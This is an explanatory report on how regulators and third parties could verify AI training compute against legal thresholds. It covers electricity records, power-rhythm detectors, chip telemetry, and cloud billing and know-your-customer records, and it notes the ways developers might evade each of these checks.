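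The chip's generation and number format can change the ceiling on computing by more than a factor of ten. The number format determines how many bits a chip uses to store each value, and chips calculate faster with fewer bits. The table gives the ceiling for the same 7,200 MWh over 30 days, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Chip | Number running on 10 MW | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 | Not available |
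| GB300 | 4,700 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 4.1 | 18 | 36 |

The GB300 row uses the speeds in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* and its "all-in" figure of 2.12 kW per chip, assuming this includes cooling. The Rubin row scales down NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips. NVIDIA presented Rubin in January 2026 for release in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

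At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the estimates for the three chips run from 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 4 bits, the estimate for Rubin would be 15 × 10^25 FLOP. When uncertainty about utilisation is included, the same electricity bill is consistent with anything from 0.5 × 10^25 to 22 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold is near the bottom of that range.

The number format matters so much because all operations count equally towards the legal threshold, whatever their precision. The European Commission tells providers to count them this way, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief*. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one but uses much less energy. In 2025 Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising. If developers move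 to smaller formats, a megawatt-hour will correspond to more computing that counts towards the threshold, even on the same chips.

Published peak speeds can also overstate the ceiling. Some count operations that the chip skips because one of the values is zero, a feature called sparsity. The specification for NVIDIA's GB300 rack gives two 4-bit speeds, 1,440 and 1,080 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). Only the lower speed matches 72 times SemiAnalysis' figure for a single chip that performs every operation, 72 being the number of chips in the rack. Using the higher speed would inflate the ceiling by a third.

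### Why a ceiling is firmer than an estimate

An outsider can calculate the ceiling without knowing utilisation, the input they know least about, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak. A ceiling also suits electricity records, which can rule out a large training run when the bill is small but can't establish that one took place.

The same conversion can be reversed to give the least energy a run of 10^25 FLOP could use. On H100s at 16-bit precision, the minimum is about 2,800 MWh. If the utility delivered 2,000 MWh during the declared period, a run on those chips stayed below the threshold at any utilisation. On Rubin chips at 4-bit precision, the minimum is only about 200 MWh, so a verifier who does not know which chips the building contains can confirm that a run stayed below the threshold only if the building used less than 200 MWh.

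At the EU's threshold, electricity records can help show that small sites and short runs stayed below the limit, but for larger ones the verifier needs other evidence. Reaching that threshold takes at least 2,800 MWh on H100s, which a 100 MW campus uses in 28 hours. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP raises the minimum tenfold to 28,000 MWh, which the same campus would use in less than 12 days. Few sites built for frontier training would stay below either minimum for long.

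The ceiling depends on an assumed power per chip. Chips running at a lower voltage can do more calculations with the same energy. If the true figure were 0.8 kW instead of 1 kW, the site in the example could run 12,500 H100s and the ceiling would rise by a quarter. A verifier should therefore choose a figure near the bottom of the plausible range. An inventory of the chips provides a separate limit that does not depend on energy.

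Even an exact count of the operations performed at a site could differ from the number the AI Act requires. Developers often have chips repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. The repeated work uses electricity, but the Commission does not require providers to count it. Erben and colleagues attribute two of the usual six operations per parameter per token to running the model forwards, so repeating the whole forward pass would add a third. The meter also covers evaluations and failed experiments, which providers may leave out. But providers must count the computing used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples they later discard, and this may have happened in another building with its own meter.

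### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

The energy used per operation varies, so a better meter would not remove these uncertainties. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch. Wider number formats involve more circuitry, the values in a calculation affect how many transistors switch, and each switch uses more energy at a higher voltage. Moving data to and from memory also uses energy.

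Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the size of these effects on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They ran the same kind of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, with 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, and the data values by a factor of 1.9. Memory location changed it by only 4%, though it would probably matter more for jobs that move more data. They could not vary the voltage, so they assumed, based on the physics, that it would add a further factor of about 1.5.

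Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. At those rates, the chips would use between 3,100 and 6,100 MWh to perform 10^25 operations, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. A verifier who knew the chip and the format and had a perfect meter could still misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of two.

In their model, the power a machine draws at any moment is

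power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where overhead is what the machine uses regardless of how much it computes. An A100 with no work to do drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had been doing before, which is 16% to 24% of its 400-watt rating. The meter gives the verifier the left-hand side of the equation. All three quantities on the right are unknown, so very different amounts of computing can produce the same reading.

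### How much hidden computing a power record leaves possible

Kimpson and colleagues measure this ambiguity with a single number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computing that a power record can't exclude, divided by the amount the machine could have done over the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. A β of 0 means the record rules out any hidden work, while a β of 1 means the hidden work could be as large as that peak amount. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

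On the A100, the worst case was 1.16. At that level, a trusted power record would hardly limit hidden work, because it would leave room for more computing than the machine could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure assumes a perfect meter and separate confirmation that the declared work really ran in the declared format, both of which help the verifier. But it also sets every unknown to its least favourable value at once, and the researchers do not show that one job could combine them all. In a direct test, they demonstrated an ambiguity of at least 0.41, so under their assumptions the true worst case for that chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

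More access brings the bound down. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| What the verifier has | Worst-case β | Where the addition would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted power record and confirmed number format | 1.16 | A meter, and checks on the developer's declaration |
| Declared work re-run under the same operating conditions | 0.34 | The developer's code and data, run on trusted machines |
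| Hidden work limited to AI calculations like two that the researchers measured | 0.071 | An assumption about what a violator would want to run |
| Narrower range for the machine's overhead | 0.059 | Knowledge that the machine was in continuous use |

β drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed, which is linked to their voltage. Without it, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. The verifier's machines must also use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. Three more A100s matched the first to within 2% to 3%. With the larger gap that the researchers suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54. The third condition is an assumption about the violator's aims that no record could confirm. The 0.059 is therefore a best case that no verifier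 could reach today.

All these figures come from one model of chip, using the chip's own energy counter in place of an outside meter. A meter on a building's power feed would also record cooling and conversion losses, which would make β larger. The researchers leave open how to extend the bound to a whole data centre, where the operator can distribute work among thousands of chips.

If the A100 results held for the 10,000 H100s in the worked example, a β of 1.16 would leave roughly 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for in 30 days, three times the EU's threshold. A β of 0.059 would leave roughly 0.15 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. Over a year, however, even a β of 0.059 would leave about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a hidden run above the threshold if the work could continue from month to month.

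### Which facts narrow the range, and who holds them

The chip inventory helps most, and outsiders such as server builders, distributors and lenders are likely to hold it. A verifier who knows the model and number of chips can look up the peak speed and choose the right row of the table of ceilings. β is a fraction of the chips' capacity, which is unknown without this information.

The number format determines which peak speed applies, but there is little outside evidence of which format was used. The developer sets it in its training software, and neither the utility nor the server builder has any reason to record it. The Commission expects providers to document the method and assumptions behind their compute estimates. A provider that used the hardware formula had to choose a peak speed, which usually reveals the format it assumed. This helps in checking the provider's arithmetic, but it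 is still the provider's own statement.

To re-run declared work, a verifier needs suitable chips that it controls, along with the developer's code, training data and intermediate versions of the model. The last three are among the developer's most closely guarded secrets, and no utility or landlord could supply them, so this check depends on the developer's cooperation or on a legal power to demand it.

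Meters closer to the chips would reduce the error from cooling and other equipment. On the assumptions in *Measured from the feed*, the boards that carry the accelerators use only about 40% of a facility's power. If a verifier misjudges the other 60% by a tenth, the estimate for the accelerators is off by 15%. A landlord's reading for a single hall excludes much of the cooling, and a reading for each server excludes nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely could require changes to the servers and thousands of sensors.

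Verifiers could also work in accelerator-hours instead of converting the whole bill into FLOP. Cloud companies commonly charge by the accelerator-hour, so their billing logs can supply the figure directly. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator-hours available at a site with the number its declared work would need. In the worked example, the site had 7.2 million accelerator-hours available. A declared run of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.6 million at 40% utilisation, leaving 1.6 million for the operator to explain.

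The right utilisation to assume is hard to choose. At 60%, the same run would need only 3.7 million accelerator-hours, leaving almost half the site's total unexplained. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high value, so that an operator can't gain unmonitored capacity by working more efficiently than the verifier expected. But an honest operator whose utilisation was 31% would have used all 7.2 million hours on the declared run and would still appear to be hiding almost half of them. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar systems have achieved, and helping inefficient operators reach that level.

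Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator infer hardware hours from the energy used in training, which would give a third estimate of training compute to compare with the provider's hardware-based and parameter-based ones. They warn that the provider's two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the provider is honest, and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. A check with a tenfold tolerance would catch only gross misreporting. At the site in the example, a developer could run every chip at full speed for the month, declare 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP and still pass. The Commission, by comparison, expects a provider's own estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

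## Can a power meter tell AI training from other work?

A monthly electricity total can put an upper limit on how much computing a site did, but it can't show whether that computing was training or inference. Faster readings might, because a large training run makes a site's power rise and fall regularly, about once a second, and inference does not. Researchers have detected this pattern in simulated data. Billing meters are far too slow to record it. Some grid instruments are fast enough, but not every data centre has one, and the instruments' owners may keep the data for less than a month.

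### Where the rhythm comes from

Training on thousands of accelerator chips proceeds in rounds called iterations. In each one, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next iteration until this exchange is finished. Calculation uses more power than communication, so the whole cluster's power draw drops at the same point in every iteration.

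*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the cycle of calculation and communication in AI training, using published measurements of chips and data centres. In the model, each iteration takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% during communication.

Inference also proceeds in steps, but requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so the mix of work changes at every step and the power fluctuates without a steady frequency. Separate groups of servers fluctuate independently, and much of the fluctuation cancels out in the total. The combined swing of N machines grows in proportion to N if they are synchronised, but only with the square root of N if they are independent. With 10,000 machines, the synchronised swing is 100 times as large as the independent one.

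For the same reason, the rhythm is much clearer in a cluster than in a single chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, which had no other chips to wait for, the chip's power draw of about 370 watts changed by only a few watts during each iteration.

### Finding the rhythm in a site's power

Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre, so they simulated five-minute recordings from a meter outside the operator's control. In one set, a large training run had 90% of the site's computing power and several small training jobs shared the rest. In the other, inference replaced the large run.

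The detector cuts each recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame and changes only gradually. The frequency can change because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested cable changes the pace of the whole run. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The tracking detector found all the runs at that level of drift, and 96% at the largest drift tested.

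These results allow a false alarm in 1% of recordings. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore also combined each day's results into a single test, designed to raise a false alarm on no more than one honest day in 1,000. They found that operators can sometimes escape detection by disguising the rhythm, but this makes training considerably more expensive.

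The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered it to 32%, because each reading then covered about one whole cycle and the rise and fall in power cancelled out. Two readings a second were enough partly because the simulated meter had no filter to remove fast changes before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

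The simulation is weakest on inference. Kimpson and colleagues built that part from descriptions of how serving software works and did not check it against real readings. If a real site's ordinary load is more regular than in their model, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

Other work can also have a regular cycle. The researchers list bulk inference jobs that repeat the same steps, servers that only read prompts under a steady load, and ordinary programs that run in a loop. The A100 chip's own power management also produced 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator what was running, not proof of training. It also doesn't show how large a training run was, so a site with permission to train small models could set it off legitimately.

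The detector also searches only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and some large runs may be slower. Suppose 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation train a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per iteration. At six operations per parameter per token, an iteration requires 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so each iteration takes almost ten seconds. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames.

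### Sensors closer to the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training from the counters built into individual Nvidia chips, read once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second was enough because the classifier drew on memory use, temperature and data transfers as well as the rhythm.

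The operator's own software reads these counters, so an operator could replay the readings from a permitted job while running a different one. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs hardware that prevents tampering, unless the checker already controls the machines, as a cloud company does with its customers' jobs.

A separate sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later version of the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the short, quiet phase in which the chip updates the model's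 parameters, which is a different signal from the one a site meter would record.

Both classifiers caught most of the training that the researchers disguised, but did worse on the hardest cases. Accuracy fell to 43% with the built-in counters. With the probe, detection of the hardest disguise ranged from 48% to 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp then added another rule, which raised detection to at least 98%.

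In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that differed from it, rather than teaching a classifier to recognise training. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. Run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 95% of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is uncertain.

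This method depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip idled, which a verifier would notice. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording. The monitor also responds to any undeclared work, so an alarm does not mean the work was training.

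| Study | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | The site's power feed | 20 (2 were enough) | Simulated sites | At least 96% of unhidden training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, training against all other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power cables | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy, training against inference and non-AI work |
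| Kimpson | One chip's power cables | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The studies also don't establish how well a detector built on one set of chips or jobs works on another. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to the new recordings, one labelled every window of declared prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake on 2.4% of windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

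A sensor on the chip's cables records far more detail than one at the site's power feed, but the verifier needs access to the servers to install it. Utilities and grid operators have no sensors on those cables, so third-party records rely on measurements at the site's power feed. The evidence on whether those measurements can distinguish AI training from other work comes only from simulation.

### What utilities and grid operators record

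A billing meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes is 1,800 times slower than one that does so every half second, and each of its readings covers about 900 iterations of a typical training run. If a site's computers draw 100 MW for 0.7 of each second and 70 MW for the rest, the average is 91 MW. The meter then records 22.75 MWh every 15 minutes, as it would for a constant 91 MW.

Billing data can still give a weak hint if it covers several days. Power use for public inference may rise and fall with users' waking hours, while a training run continues through the night. But a site that serves several time zones, or fills quiet hours with queued jobs, would look just as steady as one that trains.

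Grid companies also use faster instruments, mainly to investigate faults. The rules for wind and solar plants show what these instruments can do. Control systems are the slowest of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *PRC-028-1* (2024) cites recommendations that wind and solar plants keep control-system data at one-second resolution. At that rate, Kimpson and colleagues' detector missed two-thirds of training runs.

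Fault recorders sample much faster but record only briefly. The wind and solar requirements set a minimum of 64 samples per alternating-current cycle, or 3,840 a second on a 60-hertz grid, according to a summary by EPRI (2024), an electricity research institute. The recorder starts when triggered and saves two seconds of data, enough for about two training iterations. Cannon, an engineer at the equipment maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, warns that triggered instruments can miss oscillations lasting minutes, hours or days.

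The most useful instrument for a verifier is a dynamic disturbance recorder that runs continuously. A draft rule from ERCOT (2014) required at least 30 samples a second, 15 times the minimum needed to detect the rhythm. It let the owner send the data to a central office or store it locally. EPRI gives a retention period of 20 calendar days for wind and solar plants. If the same period applied to data centres, a verifier who requested the data at the end of a 30-day training run would be missing the first ten days.

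Many of these instruments are at substations, which may be some distance from the data centre. Under NERC's *PRC-002-5* (2026), the general standard for monitoring disturbances, the companies that own transmission lines use a set method to choose which points on the grid need fault recorders. If several customers share a substation, a recorder there may record their combined load.

### What the new grid rules require

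Large data centres can change their demand fast enough to disturb the grid, so regulators now want recorders at the sites. On 22 July 2026, about 3.8 GW of data-centre load dropped off in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, after a fault that the utility's equipment had cleared normally. NERC also reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large loads in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), but does not attribute them to training.

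In a May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC had already told transmission owners to install recorders at large computing sites or obtain access to existing ones. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when triggered. Owners should share the data with grid planners, reliability coordinators and NERC to help explain disturbances. The alert does not list AI regulators as recipients, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

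In July the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards by the end of 2026 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC invited comments on five draft standards, including CLO-003 on disturbance monitoring (NERC, 2026). The rules would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

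The August draft of CLO-003 would put the right instrument in the right position. It would require both a fault recorder and a dynamic disturbance recorder on the high-voltage side of a site's main transformer, or at the site's point of connection (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). But the duty falls on the transformer's owner, which may be the data-centre owner. In that case the recording would no longer be an outside record, because the operator could alter or withhold it. A verifier would want a second copy from the utility or a tamper-evident recorder.

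The new rules would also create a written record of what a site is for. The May alert tells grid planners to ask whether a facility will do training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or conventional computing, and suggests asking for percentages. The draft standards require information on the expected uses or behaviour of the computers, updated at least every 13 months. These answers come from the operator, so they do not independently confirm what it tells an AI regulator. But a discrepancy between the two accounts would need an explanation, especially if the operator told the planner to expect the rapid power swings of training and told the regulator that the site only did inference.

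### Batteries and power smoothing

The power swings that help a verifier also cause problems for the grid, so operators have reason to smooth them. A battery or other energy store can supply part of the power while the chips calculate, then recharge while they communicate. At the site in the billing example, if a store supplied 9 MW during calculation and took in 21 MW during communication, the meter would record a constant 91 MW. Ignoring losses, the store would move only 1.75 kWh in each cycle, a few per cent of an electric car battery's capacity. But its electronics would have to handle 21 MW, and it would charge and discharge about 86,000 times a day.

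Moderate smoothing of the power load has little effect on detection. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the swing at frequencies near the training rhythm, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles per second cut the rate to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely, but one would erase the signal at the site meter. It would not slow training, and an operator might install it only to protect the grid.

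A flat reading is therefore evidence against a large training run only if the site has no such equipment. Grid planners may be able to tell a verifier whether the site has any, because NERC's May alert asks them to collect the settings of a site's backup power supplies and details of any batteries that operate alongside the grid.

If the site smooths its load with energy storage, a meter between the storage and the chips would still record the original power fluctuations. A meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both positions are on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and if the storage is inside the server racks, the verifier's meter has to go there too.

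## What can cloud companies and data-centre landlords confirm about their customers?

A verifier with no access to the servers can ask the company that owns them. A cloud company knows how many chips it allocated to a customer and for how long, because it charges for them, and it may also log how heavily they were used. A colocation landlord knows much less, because its customers bring their own computers.

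### What a cloud company already records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles in regulating AI for "compute providers", a term that covers cloud companies and also firms such as Meta that run large data centres mainly for themselves. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they retain information about customers and their computing use. As verifiers, they check that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared. As enforcers, they deny computing to customers who break the rules, or withdraw it.

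Providers mostly need to keep records that their business already produces. Regulators could request totals for a customer, and investigators could use the detailed records after an incident to find out who trained a system.

Verifying a customer's statements takes more work. Suppose a developer has to notify the government before training a large model, and tells its cloud company that it will only train several small ones. The cloud company would compare that statement with how the developer used the chips and report any inconsistency to the regulator.

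Heim and colleagues argue that providers can establish the type and size of a job without reading the customer's code or data. The table summarises the records they list and how easily a customer could distort each one.

| Records | What they can show | Do providers collect them? | How a customer could distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | By giving a false identity |
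| Chips allocated, network layout, hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | How busy the machines were, and signs of training or inference | Often, for maintenance | By altering the job, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip activity and memory traffic inside each server | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Some do | By altering the job, probably at a cost in efficiency |
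| Code, training data and settings | Which model the customer trained, and on what | No | Not applicable |

The paper's evidence on what providers collect comes from published privacy policies and from interviews, including six with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. This shows that collecting such information is common, but a verifier could not assume that a particular company keeps the more detailed records.

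Billing records are the strongest evidence, since a customer can't use a chip that the provider has not allocated, and identity records are the weakest. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company. Doing this for every cloud customer would be expensive, but it would be feasible for the few that rent enough chips to train a leading model.

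### Counting a customer's computing

The calculation, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, is

compute = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

It is the second half of the conversion from electricity to FLOP, but the provider can look up the number of chips and the hours instead of inferring them from a power bill. Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the total is

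16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP,

five times the EU's threshold.

A provider that doesn't measure utilisation has to assume it. Erben and colleagues' range of 20% to 60% gives a total of 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total would fall below 10^25 only if utilisation was under about 8%. The billing log alone is therefore strong evidence that the customer did more than 10^25 FLOP of computing, provided the chips were not mostly idle.

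A customer's total compute use is an upper bound on what any single job used. A customer that rented 16,000 chips for three months could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered users' requests. The provider can therefore immediately rule out a large training run by a customer whose total is small, but it needs more information about customers with large totals.

Few customers are large enough to need that attention. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their own formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations for that many chips, so roughly 38,000 would be enough, but either number would stand out in any provider's accounts.

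### Identifying the job

The simplest way to guess what a large customer is doing is to look at its order. In 2024, an order for tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a very fast network was a strong sign of large-scale training. It is a weaker sign now because inference also runs on large clusters.

Activity records could also help cloud companies distinguish a large training run from a public chatbot. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, move data between servers in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet while it runs. A public chatbot receives requests and sends back answers all day. Cloud companies meter traffic into and out of their clusters, and sometimes bill for it, so their existing records would show this difference.

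Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. They caution that a provider might do worse, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A provider that classified 200 large jobs a month at that rate would get about ten wrong. Deliberate disguise makes the problem harder, as Rahman and Tajdari found with their classifier.

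Heim and colleagues suggest combining several checks. A provider would list the hardware it offers that could train a leading model, then record how known jobs behave on it. When a customer asked for that hardware, the provider would confirm their identity, ask them to declare its intended use, and use a classifier to check the job against that declaration. Staff would follow up uncertain cases.

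How much a cloud provider can confirm about a customer depends on the kind of rental. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the server, so the provider may have no access to the chips' activity counters. The provider still controls the network and knows which machines it allocated.

### Runs spread over several providers

A developer can stay below a threshold in every provider's records by splitting a run among enough providers. If six companies each supplied a sixth of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, each would count about 0.83 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Only someone who added the six totals would find that the developer had passed it.

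The developer could divide the work in two ways. It could rent about 2,700 chips from each company for the full 90 days, but then the six clusters would have to exchange results throughout the run, which would slow training and show up in the companies' traffic records. Or it could rent all 16,000 chips from one company for 15 days, save the partly trained model and move it to the next. This is easier, but the rate of computing would reveal it. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, so the developer would leave each company about three days before reaching a reportable total. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate as well as the total.

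Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of large amounts of computing. As Ansari describes the scheme, providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at data or code. A warning at 80% would catch the six-way split, because the developer's usage at each provider would reach 83% of the threshold. With a warning at 50%, the developer would need at least eleven providers to avoid it.

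Splitting a run among providers to keep each one's share below a reporting threshold becomes impractical for the largest runs. The number of providers needed is roughly the size of the run divided by the threshold, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than 50 providers to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues doubt that a developer could find even ten with enough capacity. Adding up a customer's usage across providers therefore matters most for runs a few times above the threshold.

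To add up a developer's FLOP across providers, someone has to know which accounts belong to that developer, which is hard if they are in the names of different shell companies. Providers would also have to use the same reporting periods and utilisation assumptions. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way for providers to exchange information, but warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise antitrust concerns. If each provider reported to a regulator instead, competitors would not need to see one another's figures.

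### Compute provisioning audits

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits", which would give regular compute accounting reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. If BIS let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sold only a limited amount of computing to certain customers, the audits would show whether it had kept to the limit.

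The cloud company would gather each customer's allocation logs and billing records, apply the formula, add up the customer's jobs and check the sum against the accelerator-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would send the totals, with supporting records, to BIS or to an accredited auditor, though no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade it. They would apply it only to customers in high-risk countries who exceed a set number of chip-hours.

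The proposed audit is closer to a self-report supported by billing records. Outsiders can use the records to check the company's arithmetic, which is a real improvement on an unsupported figure. But the proposed cross-check compares two numbers from the same company, so it would miss chips that the company used itself or rented out without recording the rental. An inventory of the company's chips would help. For example, a company with 50,000 accelerators has about 219 million accelerator-hours available in half a year. If it billed for 150 million, it would have to explain whether the other 69 million were idle, used by its own staff or missing from the report.

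Reporting twice a year is also slow compared with a training run. A 90-day run that began on 1 January would end three months before the half-year closed. The computing for one that began in mid-May would be split about equally between two reports, so the verifier would have to add up figures across periods as well as providers. Avellar and Grunewald do propose that cloud companies share warning signs on a platform modelled on the one American banks use against fraud.

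They also suggest that cloud companies could compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of accelerators, for instance, would need to explain why. They rate this check as weak, because a front company can choose a line of business that matches its declared use.

### What a landlord can see

Different parties may own an AI data centre's building, guard it, own the servers, protect the software and use the computing. BIS recognised this when it revised a programme for approving data centres in January 2025, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. A verifier has to find out who does what before deciding whom to ask.

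A colocation landlord's lease shows which company rented which hall, from what date and with how many megawatts of power. The landlord meters the hall's electricity, often because the tenant pays for what it uses, and keeps access logs that show who entered and when. None of these records shows which jobs ran or how many chip-hours or FLOPs they used, because the tenant runs its own software on its own servers and network.

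These records can still test parts of a declaration. If a developer declared that 16,000 H100s in a leased hall trained a model from January to March, the hall should have drawn roughly 15 MW throughout. A reading of 3 MW would contradict the declaration, and so would access logs showing that the installers did not arrive until February. A steady 15 MW would be consistent with the declaration, but also with the chips running inference instead of training, or with fewer, newer chips that each draw more power.

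The landlord may not know the developer's name, because its tenant could be a cloud company that rents the servers to someone else. In that case, the lease identifies the cloud company, and the cloud company's account records identify the developer. The two companies' records complement each other, since the landlord has an independent reading of the power and the date the hall came into use, while the cloud company knows who used the chips and for how long.

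If the developer owns both the building and the servers, there are no landlord or cloud-company records to check. A cloud company that owns a stake in the developer does have records, but it also has a financial interest in what they show.

### US rules on knowing the customer

Executive Order 14110 was the US government's first attempt to make cloud companies report on AI training. It required them to report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10^26 operations. It also placed duties on developers and required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the cloud requirement. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whether or not the customer used AI. The reporting and identity checks would not have applied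 to American customers.

The order was revoked in January 2025, and the proposed rule does not appear to have become final. Cloud companies now have no general federal duty to report a customer's large training run, so a verifier in the United States would rely on records that companies keep for their own reasons. Whether a company may legally share those records is a separate question.

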